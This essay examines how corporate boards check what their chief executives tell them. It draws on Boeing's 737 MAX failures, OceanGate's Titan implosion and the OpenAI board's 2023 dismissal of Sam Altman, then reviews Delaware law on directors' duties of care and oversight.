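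After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors relied on Muilenburg, who assured them that the plane was safe and that press reports suggesting otherwise were wrong. They held their first call about the crash on 23 November, 25 days after it happened, and attendance was optional. They then decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. That December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. A director with technical expertise would have wanted such an estimate from Boeing's own engineers, and would have seen that it contradicted Muilenburg's assurance that the plane was safe.

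Days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins emailed a proposal that the board devote a meeting to quality, from engineering design through to pilot training and certification. His experience of product safety came from outside aviation, as the former head of Medtronic, which makes pacemakers and other medical devices that can also kill customers if they are defective. In the same email he worried about giving the impression that the board had lost confidence in management, which he said it hadn't. His proposal was good but five months late, and apparently no one, including the aviation executives, had asked for such a review before.

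Zurn was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she had to take the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true. The parties settled two months later, so there was no trial. AviTrader (2021) reported that the directors stood by their actions.

### What the settlement changed

The $237.5 million settlement was by far the largest of its kind, according to Shapira and Nili, but it cost the directors nothing. Their insurers paid Boeing, The Daily Herald reported. A judge approved the deal in early 2022, according to ISS, a firm that advises shareholders.

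Shapira and Nili point to a part of the deal that other commentators had overlooked. Boeing promised to appoint, within a year, a new director with expertise in airplane safety (The Japan Times, 2021), and to keep at least three directors with relevant experience. According to the shareholders' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, those three need "knowledge, experience and/or expertise with aviation/aerospace, engineering and/or product safety oversight". The "and/or" makes the test loose. A former airline executive who had never read a safety analysis would pass it, so Calhoun and Kellner would both have qualified before the crashes. Boeing had also already added a former airline pilot and a former engine-company executive to its board that year, so it may have found the three-director requirement easy to meet.

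Other terms responded more directly to the failings that Zurn described. Boeing agreed to require reports from its chief aerospace safety officer, provide an ombudsperson for employees' safety concerns, and permanently separate the roles of chair and chief executive. These measures give directors information and make the chief executive less dominant. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* quotes Thomas DiNapoli, who oversaw one of the pension funds that sued, as hoping that the reforms would "help safeguard Boeing and the flying public against future tragedy".

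On 5 January 2024 a panel the size of a door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back, and nobody had recorded the job. The agency blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

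A director could not fairly be expected to notice four missing bolts, but one who understood manufacturing could have asked how often workers removed parts without recording it, and how much work the factory did out of the planned order. Boeing's disclosures during 2023 of wrongly drilled holes and badly fitted brackets on the 737 MAX gave directors reason to ask. The safety reforms had followed two crashes that began with a design flaw, so quite possibly everyone, including the new directors, was focused on design.

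MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Not to Organize In-House Experts* offers another explanation, that "having experts is not enough". Drawing on FAA investigations, it argues that Boeing put some experts in the wrong places and undervalued the knowledge needed to oversee whole processes. If so, even a well-qualified director would have had trouble finding anyone in the company who knew the whole process for opening and closing a panel.

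The accident is only weak evidence about whether the reforms work. Suppose Boeing had a 20% chance each year of a failure this serious, and the reforms halved it. The chance of at least one such failure in two years would still be 19%, compared with 36% without the reforms. A failure should therefore roughly halve the odds that the reforms worked. The accident does show that three qualified directors don't solve the problem, but it leaves open whether they help.

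### OceanGate

OceanGate was a small company in Washington state that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. Its founder and chief executive, Stockton Rush, built the hull from carbon fibre, an unusual material for a vessel carrying people that deep. No outside body had certified Titan. Rush claimed that sensors recording sounds from the hull and measuring how it stretched would reveal any weakness. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

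The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable and blamed them mainly on inadequate engineering and testing, but also on a workplace where people feared being fired for raising safety concerns. The investigators also saw a need for proper corporate governance. OceanGate had six directors at the time of the implosion. They met regularly, but Rush largely controlled what information they received.

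One OceanGate director was a retired Coast Guard rear admiral who had joined in 2013. A press release quoted him as hoping to bring "operational and regulatory expertise" to the industry. He told investigators that he had repeatedly explained to Rush that his background was in operations at sea. He said of naval engineering and regulation, "I have no expertise in those areas whatsoever". An investor who read the press release would have thought he was overseeing compliance, which he knew he couldn't do.

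The admiral, who still regarded Rush as a hero, recalled meetings at which Rush told the directors what the company was going to do. The directors asked some general questions and worked by consensus, and none voiced disagreement at any meeting the admiral attended. He couldn't recall receiving the bylaws, which placed the company under the board's direction.

Other directors had more relevant backgrounds. One had degrees in electrical engineering and physics and had designed particle detectors. He could presumably have read the sensor data, but a former director of engineering told the investigators that this board member was responsible for the monitoring system's hardware, so he would have been checking a safety claim that depended on his own work. A former astronaut who was also an experienced submersible pilot joined in May 2022, after the company had taken customers to the Titanic.

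### The warnings inside OceanGate

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation*, the first serious warning came from David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations. He inspected the first Titan hull and its equipment, and on 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he argued for more testing of the hull in a two-hour meeting with Rush, the director of engineering, the chief operating officer and someone from human resources. Rush recorded the meeting and fired him four days later.

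Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. The agency emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the message never arrived, and the agency did not begin its own investigation because of a backlog. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December, worn out by the legal fight. That year, more than 20 submersible professionals had also signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practice. Rush received it and called the person who drafted it.

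Rush then took the submersible down to 3,939 metres alone, and the company announced that the dive "completely validate[d]" its engineering. Even someone who knows nothing about carbon fibre should not have drawn that conclusion from one dive, which showed only that the hull had survived once. Customers needed to know how many dives it could survive, and the Coast Guard found that OceanGate never had the hull's expected life properly analysed. In April 2019 a passenger who owned a submersible heard cracks like gunshots and wrote to Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. The following month a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long.

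The director of engineering, Tony Nissen, told the investigators that he had refused that spring to approve the hull for dives to the Titanic. After the crack appeared, OceanGate told customers that it had cancelled the 2019 expedition because the support ship had pulled out. It fired Nissen in July. By Nissen's account, Rush told him over lunch that two directors thought Nissen should have known the hull was compromised. Nissen said Rush then told him that one of the two of them had to go and "It's not going to be me".

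This is Nissen's memory of what Rush claimed the directors had said, so it needs caution. If it is accurate, at least two directors knew that a hull had failed and held Nissen responsible without finding out that he had objected to using it. An hour's private conversation with him would probably have changed their view of whom to blame. Directors with no engineering knowledge could have had that conversation if a rule had required them to speak to a senior engineer before he left.

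Lochridge's list of faults concerned OceanGate's first hull, and the one that imploded was its second, but his objection to testing with people aboard applied to the company's whole approach. There were warning signs in the second hull too. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced from its eightieth dive, and afterwards the strain readings shifted. Staff could download the data after each dive and email graphs to whoever needed them, but the U.S. Coast Guard concluded that nobody analysed the data meaningfully. In the archived records for dives 75 to 83, three of the eight acoustic sensors had picked up nothing, and by 2023 the company no longer had a director of engineering who could have noticed this.

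An independent technical director could have made a large difference here with little effort, because the shift was visible in the existing graphs. Titan made three more dives in 2022, but the company then had months to examine the hull before the 2023 season. The director would also have needed to know what the system could do. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that its data could help people decide before a dive whether the hull was still fit, but that the system was not designed to predict a catastrophic failure during one. A director who accepted Rush's description of it as a live alarm might have looked at the graphs, seen that no alarm had sounded, and been satisfied.

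A layperson with a little more information could have spotted that some of the company's figures were misleading. The waiver that customers signed in 2023 described a vessel that had made fewer than 90 dives, 13 of them to the Titanic. That count included dives in the hull that had cracked, and the hull they were about to board had made only 35.

### What was missing

The three boards lacked different things, so the same appointment would not have fixed them all.

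| | Expertise | Independence | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos, 2013 to 2015 | Physicians, but no laboratory specialist | Few business ties, but strong personal loyalty to Holmes | Came largely from Holmes | Almost none, because Holmes controlled the votes |
| Boeing, 2018 to 2019 | Aviation executives, but no flight-control specialist | Mostly independent directors | No regular reports on safety | Ample |
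| OceanGate, 2018 to 2023 | An engineer and, from 2022, a submersible pilot | The engineer reportedly worked on the monitoring system | Controlled by Rush | Formal authority that the directors did not use |

Boeing's board had the power to remove its chief executive, but it fired Muilenburg only in December 2019, after both planes had crashed. Its directors most needed a routine for reviewing safety evidence. Of the three boards, Theranos's was the one where an expert, in this case a laboratory scientist, would have seen through the claims most quickly but could have done the least about them. One more director might have made the most difference at OceanGate, provided that this person had not helped build the submersible and insisted on seeing the data.

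All three boards also let the chief executive describe the company's critics. Shultz heard Holmes's view of his grandson, Boeing's directors heard Muilenburg's view of the press reports, and two OceanGate directors apparently heard Rush's view of Nissen. These directors seldom had both sides in the room, so they could not compare their answers in the way Goldman recommends.

### The trouble with studying disasters

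People know about these boards because their companies failed, which makes it hard to say how much the lack of technical directors contributed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies with unproven technology, 900 have no technical director and 100 have one. If 1% of each group ends in disaster, nine of the ten disasters will involve boards without a technical director, and anyone who read only about the disasters would wrongly conclude that having one makes disaster less likely.

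Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Every complicated project has engineers who think it isn't ready, and some of them are wrong. Other boards may have ignored a list of 26 faults and never been investigated because the product turned out well. The witnesses aren't neutral either. Lochridge and Nissen had both lost their jobs, the pension funds wanted money from Boeing's insurers, and Mattis had good reason to say that Holmes had deceived him.

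Disasters can disprove sweeping claims about boards. Robertson supported Holmes, and OceanGate had an engineer on its board, so a company can have a technically trained director and still go badly wrong. Calhoun and Kellner's cases show that industry experience does not guarantee that anyone will ask about safety. But no number of such cases could show how often a technical director prevents a disaster, because the successes leave so little trace. If Theranos's directors had kept to their decision in March 2008, Holmes would have been the former head of a struggling start-up, and hardly anyone would have heard of her board.

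## What could OpenAI's board check before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

The directors of Theranos, Boeing and OceanGate mostly believed their chief executives until it was too late, but OpenAI's directors stopped believing Sam Altman. They dismissed him on 17 November 2023, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but he was chief executive again within five days.

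Many of the people involved have since described these events under oath. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. The testimony calls for some caution because Musk owns a rival AI business and several witnesses had fallen out with Altman. It still shows more clearly than usual what directors knew and how they found out.

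### Six directors

The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI were supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it was designed to resist pressure from investors. But she thought it could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

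By November 2023 the board had six members.

| Director | Main job | Technical knowledge | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Studied computer science, then became a start-up founder and investor | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of its board | Software engineer who helped build its systems | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | One of the world's leading AI researchers | No |
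| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Programmer and former technology chief of Facebook | Yes, though Quora ran an app that used OpenAI's models |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and AI educator | Knew the field, but not as a builder of large models | Yes |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Knew AI policy and safety, but not as a builder of large models | Yes |

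D'Angelo was the most technical of the three independent directors and could presumably have followed a technical report, but he had not made a career in AI research. The board therefore had technical knowledge and independence, but mostly in different people, which is the arrangement Hambrick and colleagues warned about.

A scientist who works for the chief executive may hold back even a very serious concern until he has the votes to act on it, as Sutskever did. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The balance changed when three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023.

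Sutskever's vote was decisive. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal, the smallest possible majority. If he had sided with Altman and Brockman, the three independent directors would have had only a tie.

According to one unconfirmed report, the board had been deadlocked for about a year over adding an expert in AI safety. If the report is right, directors had noticed a gap in their expertise and been unable to fill it. But neither OpenAI's account of the later investigation nor the published excerpts from Sutskever's deposition mention the deadlock, even though Sutskever was describing how departures had shifted the balance of the board.

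### The features that had not been approved

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. It was separate from the board of directors. In December 2022, according to The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, he assured the directors that the panel had approved several features of GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for the documents and found that this was untrue.

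The journalist Keach Hagey tells much the same story in her 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, reports that Altman said the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements when it had approved only one. The summary dates this to the winter of 2022, which fits the December date. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz calls Hagey's article on the dismissal by far the best-researched account of it.

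Of the disputed statements, this one comes closest to a technical claim, because it concerned whether a product had passed a review. Toner could check it without understanding GPT-4, since she only needed to know that the panel existed, ask for its decisions and count them. Avie Tevanian made a similar request at Theranos when he asked to see the contracts behind Holmes's revenue forecasts, but Toner received the documents she asked for and he did not.

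Directors can routinely check a chief executive's assurances with little effort. If a chief executive gives the board eight false assurances in a year, and the directors ask for the paperwork behind one assurance in five, chosen at random, they have an 83% chance of catching at least one false assurance. If they do, they can start checking more often.

Toner's request established what the panel had decided, but not whether it had decided well. A director with technical expertise could have investigated further. For instance, if one of the unapproved features had let customers retrain the model on their own examples, a director who had trained models would have known that retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, and would have asked whether anyone had tested for this. The same director could have read the evidence behind the one feature that the panel did approve.

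The mismatch also does not prove that Altman lied, because he might have misunderstood what the panel had approved or confused an expected approval with a real one. Toner later said that the board took so long to act because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for such things. A board can infer little from one mistake of this kind, but it can infer more from several in a row that all make management look more careful than it was.

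### A test in India and a launch on Twitter

The directors also discovered that Altman had left things out. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the summary of Hagey's excerpt lists Altman's failure to tell the board among the directors' grievances. According to Hagey, a director learned of the test only because an employee stopped her in a hallway after an hours-long board meeting and mentioned it.

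Altman presented nothing about the test in India, so even an expert director could not have caught it by examining what he presented. The board also could not infer anything from his silence, as Milgrom's buyer does, because it had no reason to ask about such a test. It found out only because one employee was willing to speak to a director who happened to walk past.

Once the directors knew what Microsoft had done, some of their questions would have been technical, such as how many people used the model, which safeguards it had, and whether it had produced anything harmful. They would have learned from the answers whether Microsoft had skipped a formality or exposed the public to danger.

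OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath and added that she was used to the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*).

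Zilis, who was on the board at the time, gave an account that agrees with Toner's. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

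When these directors say that "the board" didn't know, they must mean its outside members. Altman sat on the board too, as did Brockman, the company's president, and Sutskever, its chief scientist, and it is hard to believe that neither of those two had heard of the product. If they had, two directors with excellent technical knowledge knew about the launch and did not tell the outside members. They may have assumed that Altman had already done so, or that the launch was not important enough to mention.

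Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, made a similar defence in The Economist, writing that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for eight months and that ChatGPT was a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen. The first point has some weight, since a chat window might not have looked like a new risk if the model was already public.

But a director who understood the technology might have disagreed. A model that anybody can talk to has different users from one that programmers reach through code, and people misuse it in different ways. The outside directors could reasonably have debated whether the launch deserved the board's attention, but they never had the chance to do so in advance.

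### What the lawyers had cleared

Altman made the last disputed claim to Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She testified by video that he told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth when he said it, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

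The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Sutskever described the episode in a memo to the independent directors, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer.

Accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that Altman released the model without one. But AI Directory reports that Murati made sure it went through the panel anyway. She ran the company's technology and was better placed to know than Molo, who was arguing a case. If she is right, Altman gave her false information but the review took place. Sutskever, who had brought the accusation to the directors, testified that he did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model.

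To check Altman's statement, a director had to ask Kwon what he had said. This required access to Kwon but no knowledge of AI, and a phone call would have produced an answer in minutes.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk at $1,500 an hour, said that, assuming Molo's version of the facts, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he did not need to in order to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

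A good deal of what went wrong at OpenAI concerned whether the board was told the truth, and a director can object to a false statement about a safety review without knowing how to conduct one. But the directors also had to judge how dangerous it would be to release the model without that review, and they couldn't work that out from general principles of governance.

### Which discrepancies took expertise to catch?

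| Claim or omission | How directors learned of the discrepancy | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| The panel had approved GPT-4 features | Toner asked for the documents | A request for documents |
| Nobody mentioned Microsoft's test in India | An employee told a director | A source among staff |
| Nobody announced ChatGPT to the board | Outside directors saw it on Twitter | Public information |
| Lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | Murati told Sutskever, who wrote to the independent directors | A source among staff |

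Directors without any technical knowledge could have caught all four. The board also discovered that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, and this took no technical knowledge either because it was a matter of legal ownership. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund. These cases count against the strongest version of the argument for technical directors, which is that a lay board cannot check anything a technology company's chief executive says.

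These discrepancies count for less than they seem to, however, because they are only the ones the directors caught. A board made up mostly of people who do not build AI models will tend to catch only the problems that can be found without that expertise. If Altman or his staff had misread an evaluation or chosen a test that was too easy, the directors' methods would not have revealed it. There is no evidence that this happened, but there is also no sign that the independent directors had a way to find out.

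Toner's expertise probably helped, although it was not the kind needed to read test data. She studied how governments and companies should handle AI, so she had reason to know what a safety panel was for and to care whether a feature had gone through one. A retired banker could have made the same request but might not have thought of it. The independent review described in Lowry and colleagues' interviews came about in much the same way.

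### The case against Altman

By the autumn of 2023 the independent directors had stopped relying on Altman's word. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about him, including his resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders. Toner said the directors had come to feel they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She said that after she co-wrote a paper in October that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She also testified that the dismissal had no single cause, according to Fortune (2026).

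The published accounts differ on who gathered the evidence, but they are compatible. The summary of Hagey's excerpt names Murati, Toner and Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by several staff members, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Amodei had left to found Anthropic well before 2023, so his notes must have concerned earlier events, while Sutskever wrote his memo for this board.

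Sutskever's testimony is the best guide to what the board could check. He said that the independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots, and that he then prepared a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the trial he had spent about a year collecting evidence.

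The board's leading scientist made an important contribution, but mostly as an insider whom colleagues trusted. His memo was about how Altman treated people and what he told them, so a senior lawyer or head of personnel in the same position could have written much of it.

The memo also had a serious weakness, because most or all of its screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He never spoke to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. In the memo, he suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so. He said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to several people named in the memo.

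For many of the incidents, Sutskever, the chief scientist, was repeating what Murati, the chief technology officer, had told him. The independent directors may therefore have mistaken what was largely one witness's account for two. If they had put Goldman's question to Sutskever and asked what he had checked himself, he would often have had to answer that he had checked nothing. Sutskever said in 2025 that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

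Murati's evidence may still have been accurate. She knew about the conversations first-hand and later repeated the main points under oath. She had also wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so she was less likely to have invented things to remove him, though by 2026 she was running a competing company. But even accurate evidence is hard to defend to hundreds of people demanding an explanation if nobody has checked it.

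### The investigation, the rebuttal and the verdict

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

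This finding concerned the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. It did not clear him of misleading the board about safety, though people often cite it as if it had. A director can be content with a product and still object to a false statement about who approved it, and Toner denied that an alarming technical advance had prompted the dismissal. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which complained about Altman's candour, accurately described the board's decision and reasons.

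WilmerHale's investigators criticised the board for acting in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published a short summary instead of the full report, and the summary contains no ruling on whether the statements about GPT-4, India or GPT-4 Turbo were true. Toner has criticised the company for not publishing the rest.

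Taylor and Summers relied on the investigation when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they argued that safety concerns had not required a change of leadership, and they described Altman as good to work with. Neither was on the board in 2022 or most of 2023, so they had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman told it then. Their own experience with him is relevant but does not show how he treated their predecessors.

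Altman has also rejected the accusations. At the trial, Molo listed four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

The jury did not have to choose between them, because on 18 May 2026 it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members deliberated for less than two hours (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). One of Musk's lawyers told reporters, "This one is not over" (Michigan Public, 2026), and said that they would appeal.

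OpenAI won the case because Musk missed the deadline for his claims about its charitable mission. The verdict did not settle whether Altman deceived his directors, which was only part of the background to the suit. Altman denies deceiving them, but the best evidence on the question is still the sworn testimony against him from four close colleagues.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The board's plan seemed to work at first. The directors voted to remove Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told the public that he had not been candid but would not say what he had done.

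Employees and executives wanted to know why the board had dismissed Altman. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati testified that she pressed for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But much of the directors' most detailed evidence had come from Murati herself, and they could hardly share it with the staff without exposing her as the source.

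McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The directors had no comparable way to reach the staff. Sutskever said he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and that Toner did not attend every meeting in person. Most employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a few part-time directors they didn't know, who would not explain why they had dismissed him.

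Many employees also had money at stake, because they held shares in a company that investors had recently valued at around $80 billion. Nearly everyone at OpenAI, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. The threat was realistic because Microsoft had offered Altman a job.

He had badly misjudged his colleagues, who he testified he had not expected "to feel strongly either way". He thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". Mowshowitz likewise thought the old board lacked gravitas, and having an AI researcher on it would not have fixed that. An experienced chair might have hired investigators first, secured Microsoft's support and prepared an explanation that protected the sources.

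Such preparation was risky because Altman might have learned of it and rallied his supporters before the vote, as Sutskever feared. Elizabeth Holmes needed only about two hours to talk her directors out of replacing her. OpenAI's directors avoided that danger by moving fast and in secret, but this hurt them afterwards because they had no finished inquiry to show anyone.

The directors also disagreed about how much they were willing to lose. According to Sutskever, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them. The power to dismiss a chief executive is much less useful to a board that cannot accept the consequences, and by then one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman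 no longer supported the decision.

On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Altman was out of his job for less than a week and off the board for less than four months. Any chief executive who watched these events would have come to expect a lighter penalty for being caught misleading a board, and so would have had less reason to avoid doing it.

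An independent technical director might have improved the board's chances. Because they would not have worked for Altman, they would have had less reason to wait a year before speaking. They could have questioned McGrew, Ryder and Kwon directly instead of relying on screenshots, and might have explained the board's worries to researchers in their own terms. But nearly all of OpenAI's researchers, who had not been shown the memo, sided with Altman even though they already knew and admired Sutskever.

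## Does the law require directors to have expertise?

No law required OpenAI's directors to know anything about AI when they dismissed Sam Altman. The nonprofit they ran is a Delaware corporation, and to qualify as a director under the Delaware Code, someone only has to be a natural person. A corporation can add other qualifications in its charter or bylaws, so it could reserve a seat for somebody who can read a test report.

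Delaware's courts influence boards by enforcing the duties that directors owe the company, usually after something has gone wrong and a shareholder has sued. If those duties required directors to understand the company's technology, boards would have a strong reason to recruit directors with technical expertise.

### What directors must know before they decide

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they make a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, grossly negligent in approving its sale. They had approved it at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had seen no documents to support the price. Several of the outside directors had run large companies, but they had too little information about this sale.

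The ruling alarmed directors, and the next year Delaware allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. According to the Delaware Department of State, the clause is meant to encourage good-faith risk-taking and cannot excuse disloyalty. Most large companies have one, so a director who was merely careless about a technical claim rarely has to pay damages.

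A board that never looks into a product's safety may not have made a decision. Inaction breaches a director's duty only if it is bad enough to count as disloyalty, according to H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, part of an online law casebook. The Caremark duty covers such cases.

### The Caremark duty and a maker of ice cream

Directors can breach the Caremark duty by never trying to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, a shareholder has to show bad faith, which roughly means the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Bad faith counts as disloyalty, so the charter clause doesn't protect them.

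Directors are not liable merely because their company's compliance system fails. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke rules against money laundering, but the directors had put serious effort into a compliance programme, and the case against them failed.

Shareholders had more success against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and compared them with what management knew. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes for 2014 recorded only one discussion of sanitation, when an executive told the directors that an outside audit had gone well. A month after the first recall, the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and encouraging the staff to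 make wholesome products.

A lower court dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and the court thought the shareholder was really complaining that these had not worked. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Strine wrote in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that the audits and inspections informed management, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that management must report on it. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. Like the 2021 Boeing ruling, his decision established only that the case could continue.

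Strine also made clear that directors only have to try to set up a reasonable monitoring system. They have wide freedom to design it, and judges don't assess how well it worked. A board of lawyers and bankers that received listeria results every quarter but sincerely misunderstood them would therefore probably be safe from a Caremark claim.

The court examined the directors' independence much more closely. It doubted that W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, could judge impartially whether the company should sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981 and later promoted him, and the Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Rankin's technical knowledge, such as whether he could interpret a laboratory report, did not affect the outcome.

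At Blue Bell, reports to the board might well have been enough, because a director doesn't need to know microbiology to see that repeated positive tests for listeria in an ice cream factory are a serious problem. Directors who receive the results of an AI safety evaluation may need help even to tell whether the results are good or bad.

The Blue Bell case has gone further than any other of its kind. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reported that the trial would be the first to test how far Caremark claims can go. When the trial ended in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about how the company reported problems had surprised the court. Other companies have settled before a judge could decide whether their directors were liable,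 including the drug distributor Cencora for $111 million and Meta for $190 million. Boards therefore have a financial reason to take the duty seriously, even though shareholders rarely prove a breach.

### Two lawsuits against Boeing

In 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn let shareholders proceed with a suit against Boeing's board over the two 737 MAX crashes, largely because the board had received no regular reports on safety. Shareholders sued again after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024, and she dismissed that suit on 13 August 2026.

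This time the board's papers contained detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, and on what management was doing about the problems. The shareholders argued that so many warnings amounted to a red flag. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Those three work at a law firm that represents Boeing, but Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, also stress how hard it remains to plead bad faith, even after events that make headlines.

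Zurn had a good reason to rule this way, because managers would send boards less bad news if courts punished boards for receiving it. But the ruling also means that a thick file of reports can protect directors even if they don't understand it. If a chief executive put the one alarming result on page 200, lay directors would have a monitoring system that satisfies the law, but they would learn very little from it. Larkin and colleagues advise directors to review their monitoring and reporting functions, which a board can do without changing any of its members.

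### When directors may take the chief executive's word

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code further reduces the pressure on directors to acquire expertise. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on information from its officers, employees and board committees, or on outside experts. According to H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), the rule exists because directors can't be expected to verify every detail. Without a rule like this, few people would join the board of a company whose accounts run to thousands of pages.

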